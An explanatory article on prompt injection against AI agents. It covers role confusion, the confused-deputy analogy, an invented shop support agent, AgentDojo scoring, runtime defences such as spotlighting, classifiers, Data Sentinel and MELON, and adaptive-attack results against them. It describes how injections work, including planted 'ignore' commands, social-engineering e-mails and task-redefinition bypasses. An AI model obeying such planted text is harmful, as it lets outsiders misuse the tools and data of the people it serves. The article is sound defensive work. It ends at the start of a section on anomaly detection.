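# Prompt-injection defences, anomaly detection and access control for AI agents: what each can stop

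## What is prompt injection, and where along an agent's path can it be stopped?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. Someone with no authority to instruct the model gets text that reads like an instruction into its input, and the model acts on it. This usually makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an AI agent send a payment or leak a record, because an agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool call is the agent's request to run a function outside the model, such as sending an e-mail or querying a database.

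Developers can try to recognise or resist the attack while the agent runs, or they can limit what the agent can do, whatever text it has read. Knowing how an agent turns text into action helps show where each approach can be applied.

### One stream of text

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The model starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request. It may fetch reference documents, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, naming the tool and its parameters. The runtime, which is ordinary software around the model, executes the call and returns the result as more text. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

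All these texts sit in one context memory. Separators mark where the system prompt ends and a tool result begins, but the model processes everything as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), which it uses only to predict the next token. A web page that the agent has just opened therefore affects the next tool call by the same mechanism as the developer's instructions.

Developers train models to respect the separators, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found a case where the labels had little effect on how a model internally classified text. The paper used "role probes", simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which role, such as user or the model's own reasoning, the model assigns to each token. The researchers trained the probes on identical web text inside different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect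 of the label. They then tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text, so the scores depended far more on the style of the text than on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

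Larger models do not obviously solve this problem. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 separated instructions from data better than GPT-4, and conjectured that scale alone was unlikely to solve the problem. Those models are now old, and newer ones do ignore crude attempts. When Ye's team hid an ordinary fake command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in at most 2% of runs. Ye and colleagues attribute such results largely to training on familiar attacks. If so, attacks with unfamiliar wording could still succeed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

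### The SQL comparison and the confused deputy

Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He described an experiment in which Riley Goodside told GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt instead, which GPT-3 did. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

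SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by setting the structure of the query first and supplying the input afterwards as a plain value, so the database never parses it as a command. A table in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups this attack with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, which also predate prompt injection and also make a system treat data as commands. Engineers contained all three mainly by changing the structure of the system, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. The table lists the fix for prompt injection as "open".

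In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that engineers who treat the two alike will expect a fix equivalent to the parameterised query, and that one may never come. Parameterised queries work because databases already treat instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so he describes detecting attacks, training the model to prefer its instructions and marking the data as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the attack, which is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof about every future one.

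He proposes a different ancestor, the confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's short essay *The Confused Deputy*, about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so it could store usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

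No check failed. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. He also notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. His remedy was the capability, a token that both designates one file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply.

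The classical confused deputy problem can be fixed, because a programmer can make the compiler keep its two authorities apart. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can enforce that separation in it. The owner's text and the stranger's text have already mixed by the time the model produces a call. Designers can only reduce the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it can do. He advises them to assume that, in the worst case, the attacker can use the agent's tools directly, to put deterministic safeguards (ordinary code, with no language model in it) around the agent's actions, and to drop the use case if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

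Narisetty and colleagues do accept the analogy with SQL injection, but they give much the same engineering advice, which is to enforce the separation outside the model because the model cannot enforce it. The disagreement over the analogy is mostly about what people will expect to buy. An engineer thinking of SQL injection may look for a product that stops prompt injection, and the NCSC warns readers in its post about any vendor who claims to have one.

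### Direct and indirect injection

Goodside's translation example is direct injection, because the hostile text arrived in the user's own message. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, who may never see them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when chatbots had only just begun to read web pages. It described pages planted where a search will find them, e-mails sent straight to an assistant, and text that a victim copies and pastes without looking. The harms it listed included stolen personal data, false summaries of other people's e-mails, and messages that make an assistant forward the attack to its owner's contacts.

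Indirect prompt injection has since moved beyond the laboratory, though only to a limited extent. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google searched an archive of two to three billion web pages a month and saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Forcepoint found a page with instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. Other finds were pranks, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird, and neither company saw sophisticated coordinated campaigns. The 32% is a relative increase, so it does not show how common such pages are, and Google's scan covered static websites but not private e-mail.

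### A shop's support agent

E-mail is the route that matters in the following invented case. An online shop runs a support agent that handles 1,000 sessions a day. The agent reads e-mails that anyone can send, looks up orders, sends e-mail, and issues refunds of up to 100 euros. One day a hostile e-mail comes in. It may ask the agent to do any of four things:

- (a) delete a customer's account, for which the agent has no permission;
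- (b) refund the attacker's own order, though no refund is due;
- (c) mail another customer's address to an outsider;
- (d) give the shop's staff a false summary of the case.

All of these will take the same path as an honest request. Suppose a customer writes that a 35-euro lamp arrived broken. The mail system delivers the text, and the runtime places it in the model's context next to the shop's instructions. The model looks up the order and then proposes a call to refund the 35 euros. At this point the refund is still only text. The runtime sends the call on, and a permission check accepts or refuses it. If the check accepts it, the payment system moves the money and the log gains another line. An agent's trace is the record of its tool calls, their arguments and their results in one session.

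Controls can sit at each of these points.

| Point on the path | What happens there | Controls that sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | The e-mail enters the agent's context | Content classifiers that screen for injections; labels for provenance, the record of who could have written the text |
| Model | The model reads everything as one stream and produces the next step | Training and prompt markings that favour the shop's instructions |
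| Proposed call | The runtime receives a tool name and arguments | An enforcing proxy, which compares each call with a policy and can refuse it |
| Permission check | The service behind the tool examines the agent's credential | Scoped authorisation: a credential valid only for named actions, resources and a limited time |
| Resource | The order database or payment system carries out the call | The system's own rules, such as a refund ceiling |
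| Log | The trace records what happened | Behavioural anomaly detection, which raises an alert when actions depart from the normal pattern |

In a real product, some of these points merge. A proxy may hold the credential itself, and an anomaly detector may sit ahead of the payment system and delay a call instead of analysing it afterwards. The order still matters because a control can act only on the information available at its own point. A classifier can examine the e-mail but not how the model will respond to it. A permission check can examine a refund call, but the call looks the same whether it was prompted by a customer's broken lamp or by something an attacker made up.

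The check refuses the deletion (a) even if the request completely fools the model. The refund (b) and the leaked address (c) use permissions that the shop granted on purpose, so they are in-scope misuse, meaning harm done through actions the agent is permitted to take. Hardy's billing file is the same kind of case. The false summary (d) needs no forbidden call and perhaps no unusual one. It reaches the staff as ordinary text and causes harm when a person acts on it.

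The log has a related weakness. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an attacker who uses a minor tool to inherit a procurement agent's excessive privileges. The attacker approves payments, and the audit log looks legitimate because every entry names a trusted agent. The shop's log would record the attacker's refund the same way.

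The NCSC post recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Strictly applied, this would bar the shop's agent from issuing any refund after reading a customer's e-mail, even though issuing such refunds is its job. Willison's better-known warning sign is the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent has all three. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* report of June 2026 that attacks also work where only two are present. The refund (b) fits his point, since the attacker gains without any private data leaving the shop.

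### What the attacker can and cannot do

To judge a claim about a defence, one needs to know which attacker it faced. Narisetty and colleagues set out the assumptions about the attacker that are now standard in this field. The attacker writes the content of at least one channel that the agent reads, and knows how the system works, including its defences. An attacker who can revise the attack against those defences, as this one can, is called adaptive. The attacker does not control the model's weights (the numbers that training produced and that determine its behaviour) or the enforcement layer (the code that checks and refuses calls). For the shop, this is someone who can send any number of e-mails with any content, but has not broken into the proxy or stolen the agent's credential.

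The standard assumption that the attacker knows the defences is deliberately harsh. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running and sees only whether an injection worked. Someone trying to get a refund from the shop is in about that position, because they see only whether the money arrives. A defence that fails against this weaker attacker will also fail against the standard one.

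The threat model also trusts the user, which makes the shop an awkward case. Its agent works for the shop, so a customer's e-mail counts as third-party content and an attack inside it as indirect. Yet the e-mail also contains the request the agent is there to handle. Telling the agent to ignore everything customers ask for would be safe, but it would stop the agent from doing its job. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, in which the agent may legitimately act on what it reads, and criticise many defences and tests for overlooking them. Ma and colleagues found attacks considerably more successful when the user names no action and leaves the choice to the content, as in much of customer support.

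### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Many of the measurements in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set that simulates four workplaces: an office suite with e-mail and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and invented data. A user task is a legitimate job for the agent, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and the test plants text meant to achieve that goal where the agent will come across it. Each pairing of a user task with an injection task in the same workplace is one security case.

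Ordinary code then inspects the simulated workplace and decides whether the attacker's goal came about. The designers avoided a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the goal:

attack success rate = cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task ÷ all cases run

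An agent that refuses all work has an attack success rate of zero, so AgentDojo also reports utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, both with and without an attack. A single run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack, for example if the agent pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker.

The benchmark's first release had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, while *SecOPD* (2026) used version 1.2.1, which has 949 security cases. All the added cases are in the office suite, which grew from 240 to 560 and now makes up nearly three-fifths of any overall average, compared with 144 cases for the bank. In only 17% of the original cases were the tools required for the user's task also enough to carry out the attack. Misuse of tools the task already requires, as in the shop's cases (b) and (c), therefore accounts for a minority of the overall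 score, and the false summary (d) hardly fits a score based on malicious actions.

Debenedetti and colleagues meant others to add new attacks to their test set as defences improved. Many evaluations instead run the fixed texts that come with it, and Ma and colleagues show that the resulting scores often greatly overstate how well a defence works. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker can send a hundred e-mails to a support address for almost nothing. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

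## How do runtime defences against prompt injection work, and how well do they hold?

A runtime defence is meant to detect or resist an injection while the agent is running. The online shop could add one without changing what its support agent is allowed to do.

Some of these defences screen the incoming text or change how the runtime presents it. Others run an extra test to see how the text affects a language model. Nearly all are added to a model whose developer has already trained it to rank instructions by source.

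### Training the model to rank instructions

The developer's system prompt comes first in this ranking, then the user's request. Tool results, such as the text of an e-mail, come last, and the model should not follow any instructions in them. During training, the model learns the ranking from example conversations in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one and the reply follows the higher-ranked one. This makes the agent less likely to obey a planted command, but adds no separate check while it runs.

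The ranking is only a tendency the model learned in training, and it holds only as far as the training examples generalise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences of this type, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, whose developers add attack examples to the training data. Most of the attempted attacks on them imitated system-level text, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

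Training on more examples of attacks may not help much. Researchers working on image classifiers found years ago that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Nasr and colleagues recall that models became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against them during training, and then only to the kinds of attack used. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more injection attacks. Zorz warns that a large collection of attacks may be the same one repeated.

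### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting changes the model's input without changing its weights. Before the runtime adds an e-mail to the context, ordinary code puts special markers around it, and the system prompt tells the model to treat anything inside them as data rather than instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses the technique to isolate untrusted inputs, alongside hardened system prompts and a product named Prompt Shields. Nasr and colleagues describe a version that marks the trusted text instead. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on that request.

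Both methods add only a few words to the context, but neither checks anything. The markers affect the model's next step only as much as the model follows them. Some of the injections that succeeded against sandwiching presented the attacker's action as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't counter such an injection, which relies on the agent trying to finish that task.

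### Screening with a content classifier

A content classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that scores how likely a passage is to be an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the runtime withholds the passage or replaces it with a standard refusal. PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from the firm Protect AI all work this way. Their developers took a model of the BERT family, an older kind of language model that suits classification, and trained it further on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. The PromptGuard version in the tests below has only 86 million parameters, so running it on every e-mail takes little compute. Google's Model Armor does a similar job, but it is proprietary.

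Classifiers fail in two ways. First, they are neural networks themselves, so an attacker can search for wording that both gets past the classifier and hijacks the agent. Second, many successful injections don't look hostile. An honest customer and a fraudster would both write "Please refund order 4417." Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors cannot flag such texts, especially out of context, without raising many more false alarms on harmless ones.

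### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection tests suspect text by including it in a language model's input alongside a task with a known answer. In Data Sentinel, the example that Nasr and colleagues tested, the system prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows, which in the shop's case would be the e-mail. The system treats the e-mail as safe if the detector returns the key. Otherwise, the e-mail has presumably diverted the detector from its task, and the system flags it. Data Sentinel's developers trained the detector against the strongest attacks their procedure could produce and reported almost no missed attacks.

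The check can miss an e-mail that distorts the shop's real task without disrupting the dummy one. To test this, Nasr's team gave the target model one job, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and had the attacker try to make it do another, such as spotting spam. The attack they describe redefined the terms of the job without telling the model to abandon it. They bypassed the detector every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's job with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as a model with no defence.

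### Running the agent again without the user's request

MELON looks for tool calls that do not depend on what the user asked. It first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs from the first run. Writing a summary does not require making payments or sending e-mail, so if the second run still produces one of the recorded calls, MELON infers that the tool outputs contain an injection.

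An injection escapes MELON's check if it takes effect only when the user's real request is present. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker no information about MELON, yet it succeeded 76% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B because its search happened to find such injections. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON succeeded 95% of the time.

The shop's fraudulent refund, case (b), would probably get past MELON without any such tricks. The agent's job is to deal with complaints, and the hostile e-mail makes a false one. The model pays the refund in the normal run but only summarises the complaint in the masked run. The call depends on the agent's real task, just as an honest refund would, so MELON has no basis for flagging it. MELON also runs the model a second time in every session, which adds expense and delay.

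### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve published defences. Three rely on prompts, three on training, four on filters, and two (Data Sentinel and MELON) on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Ten address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden output.

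All the attacks repeat the same loop. They propose a text, score its effect on the target, keep the better candidates and revise them. The four families of attack differ in how they revise. Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to estimate which wording changes would help. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of an attacking language model based on the scores. Search methods have a language model rewrite the promising candidates, a procedure modelled on evolution. In human red-teaming, people do the revising. For this, the team held an online competition with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Competitors could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission and then try again.

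These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's paper, for instance, reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ failed in every case the team tried.

The clearest comparison comes from 80 AgentDojo cases in the office, Slack and travel suites, with up to 800 queries for the search attack in each. These are the results of Nasr and colleagues for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

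| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
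| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The median leaves out cases where the search never succeeded. PromptGuard did hardly anything to stop even the fixed attack. PIGuard did best on security, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it as without it, so the shop's support agent would often fail to help customers. The team doubts the filters would keep what robustness they showed if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

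GPT-5 Mini held up better. The search reached a 75% success rate against it with no added defence and 47% with spotlighting. On 80 cases, that gap is too large for sampling error alone, although the team notes that results can vary a good deal between runs of the search. Spotlighting may therefore help some models. The fixed attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini in every configuration, even with no added defence, so a test limited to that attack would have shown no weakness.

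People did better than the search software on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one human competitor succeeded in each. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search got one run. Still, the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also counts human red-teaming among the methods that work against frontier models, and points to a later public competition in which people breached several of these models.

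The competition also included pairs of challenges that set the same task with and without a defence. MELON lowered the share of successful submissions for five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. The share rose for four of the six with spotlighting and for five with PromptGuard. These increases are probably noise, since the defences are unlikely to help attackers, each pair used only one task, and competitors of very different skill chose what to attempt. The results suggest that MELON made attacks harder for people, but they show no consistent benefit from spotlighting or PromptGuard.

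The team deliberately made the experiment hard for the defences. In the filter tests, the attacking software received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider writing to the shop would never see. The team also warns that its rates can't be compared across all twelve defences, because it followed each original paper's test. It left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, since the attacks would fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The results do show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is not evidence that a defence is secure.

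### Which later defences have faced such a test

Ma and colleagues ran ten defences against AutoDojo's adaptive attacker. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones through. As expected, this is well below the 71% in the table, because the test used a different model and an attacker with less information and a smaller budget. Some of the ten defences gave real protection, especially those that constrain the system around the model.

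*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that tries to identify what caused each tool call, faced a test closer to the one Nasr's team used. Its developers gave the attacker a description of the defence, let it see which calls had been blocked, and allowed 200 tries per case. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers report that adaptive attacks succeed roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time against their system, which enforces a policy on tool calls from outside the model.

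*RAISED* (2026) shows how an adaptive attack test can be inconclusive. RAISED is a training method, and its developers claim robustness only against fixed attacks. They also tried an adaptive attack tool called PISmith, but for most combinations of model and defence no attempt earned any reward, so the tool had nothing to improve on. A developer could easily have published that as an attack success rate of zero. The RAISED developers instead reported no robustness result from the test and wrote that a failed optimisation run is not evidence of robustness. That seems right, because a stronger tool or a patient person might have found an attack that earned some reward and then improved on it.

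### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025 and are now out of date, but they show how repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate (4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred). Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly place them in coding tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which Anthropic's system card (the developer's published report on a new model's tests) describes as a test of tool use. The card has one chart for indirect injection alone and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks, and The Decoder does not specify which chart the figures come from. In Anthropic's coding test, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the same model 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200, when the model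 used extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons at length before acting).

Suppose every attempt had the same probability of success, p, whatever happened in the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.047, this gives a prediction of 38% for ten attempts, which is not far from the reported 33.6%. For a hundred attempts, the prediction is 99%, far above the reported 63.0%.

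The most likely explanation is that the benchmark averages over targets of unequal difficulty. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.63 × 0.075, or 4.7%. Ten attempts would succeed against 34% of all targets and a hundred against 63%, which almost exactly matches the reported series. Other mixtures would fit the three numbers about as well, so we can't conclude that 37% of the targets were immune. Similarity between attacks would also make the success rate rise more slowly with repeated attempts, because a reworded version of a failed attack will probably fail too.

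The shop is a single target, and its owner cannot tell from the 63% average whether it is one of the soft ones in this example. If it is, at least one of a hundred e-mails will almost certainly succeed. The relevant measure also depends on the type of harm. One success is enough to leak a customer's address, case (c), so the chance of at least one success is what matters there. With fraudulent refunds, every success loses the shop more money, and the expected number of refunds grows in proportion to the number of e-mails until somebody notices, whether or not the attempts are independent.

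An attacker can also do better than the formula by revising later attempts based on earlier ones. This benchmark doesn't include such revision, because Gray Swan built it from attacks that had already worked on several models. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores stayed low until it found a few texts that partly worked, and then climbed quickly.

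### The newest figures for models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) replaces the old Gray Swan benchmark with a newer one because Claude models had come close to the best possible score on the old one. Gray Swan built the new test with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, which the builders chose because they worked across several models. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards.

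These are still replayed attacks, but the card also reports three tests, here with extended thinking on, in which attackers refine their attacks. The "probes" are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and "auto mode" adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

| Setting | Attacker | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Software tuned on earlier models; 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios breached | Probes: 0.18%; 4 scenarios |
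| Operating a computer through its screen | Software tuned on these same cases; 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario breached | Probes: 0.25%; 1 scenario |
| Web browsing | Professional red-teamers; 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios breached | Auto mode: none; no scenario |

This is a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the line. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and in 81 of 129 scenarios. Newer models aren't always safer, though. In the same test, attacks succeeded less often against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 (0.93%) than against Opus 5, but far more often against Claude Mythos 5 (29.7%).

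The computer-use row shows that some targets are more vulnerable than others. About 15 of the attacker's 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was roughly 7.5%, so the overall average of 0.54% understates the risk to a product that resembles it.

The zeros in the browser row are also uncertain. Even if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of a larger population, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The sample also may not resemble what an attacker tries next. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that recorded no successful attacks, after which the researcher Johann Rehberger reached a success rate of roughly 60% to 80% in a small, targeted sample.

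Results for one setting don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards. When the same model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

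Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker provides comparable numbers for models released since the summer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the shop is choosing between hosting an open-weight model with a good filter and renting one of the most robust closed models, these gaps suggest that the model will probably matter more than the filter.

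Developers' own figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors. The card reports a robustness score, where higher is better. Security vendors, by contrast, have an interest in showing that attacks succeed. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is difficult to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure.

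### Injection as social engineering

Attackers have changed their methods as models have improved. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that early attacks could be as simple as a direct command in a Wikipedia article, but the most effective ones they now see resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. Their example is an e-mail, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting. It lists tasks and claims that the reader's assistant is already authorised to take the step the attacker wants. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the agent to go through the day's e-mail in depth.

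This creates a problem that better classifiers may not solve for filters, which are meant to separate malicious text from ordinary text before it reaches the agent. Shadwell and Spânu say that such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one has become as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs. At the shop, a true complaint about a broken lamp and a false one can use the same words.

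They offer no counts to support the trend, and it may not describe all attacks. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter describes attackers moving towards long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A classifier has a better chance of spotting such a passage than text that reads like a friendly e-mail. The successful texts that Nasr and colleagues collected include both kinds. Attackers most likely use whatever works on the target, so a filter that catches one style will push some of them towards the other.

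OpenAI responds by limiting what a deceived agent can do. Shadwell and Spânu compare the agent with a customer service employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so it caps refunds and flags likely phishing. Shadwell and Spânu look for a source (a way for an outsider to influence the agent) combined with a sink (an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

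This kind of control would help with the leak of the customer's address in the shop example, because the data would be going to an outsider. It would help less with the false summary in case (d), which goes to the shop's staff, who are supposed to receive summaries.

Shadwell and Spânu say that in most of the attacks they know of, the agent refuses because of its safety training, and the restrictions deal with the rest. They also expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human employee would. David C is less hopeful, and sees the language model as an inherently confusable deputy. OpenAI was also less hopeful in December 2025, when it admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes. The results for Opus 5 give some support to the more hopeful view. But even a more intelligent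 model cannot know whether a lamp is broken without evidence, such as a photograph or a courier's report.

### Why keep defences that an expert can break

Nasr and colleagues still recommend keeping detectors as a useful but limited component, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the attacks that Google and Forcepoint found on public websites were unsophisticated. An organisation that removed its classifier because experts can beat it would also let through the crude attacks it had been blocking.

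Against more capable attackers, these defences still reduce the number of successes. In Anthropic's coding test, probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by about two-thirds and breached scenarios from 13 to 4. For Opus 4.8, they cut the success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% and breached scenarios from 23 to 15. But for Mythos 5, the success rate barely changed, and breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance.

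Defences also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed. On average, one attempt in 179 succeeded against Opus 5 in the coding test without probes, and one in 556 with them. In the experiments by Nasr's team, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to 46 when PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 14 to 37 when MetaSecAlign replaced the Llama model it is derived from. Software can send 46 queries in minutes, so this would not stop anyone who can practise on a copy of the system. It is a greater obstacle for an attacker who has to practise on the real shop. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the details of the deployment they are attacking, and that every further attempt raises the chance of detection. Someone monitoring a support address could notice several hundred strange e-mails.

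How a product owner combines these defences also matters. Nasr's team found that attacks got past every combination of detectors they tried. Detectors that read the same e-mail and were trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's auto mode pairs a probe on incoming text with a classifier on outgoing tool calls, so text that gets past the probe still has to produce a call that the classifier accepts. With Opus 4.8 in the browser, that combination reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.08%. The card gives no separate browser figures for the two layers, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

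## What can behavioural anomaly detection catch, and how many false alarms does it raise?

A hijacked agent does most of its damage through tool calls, which leave a trace even when the hostile e-mail looked harmless. Behavioural anomaly detection checks that trace for signs of a hijack. Its value to the online shop depends on whether hijacked sessions look different from normal ones, and on how many normal sessions it flags by mistake.

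### From a log to an alert

A software gateway between the agent and its tools can record every call. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which pass through the gateway. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which are often confidential. David C recommends a fuller log, potentially including everything the model reads and writes.

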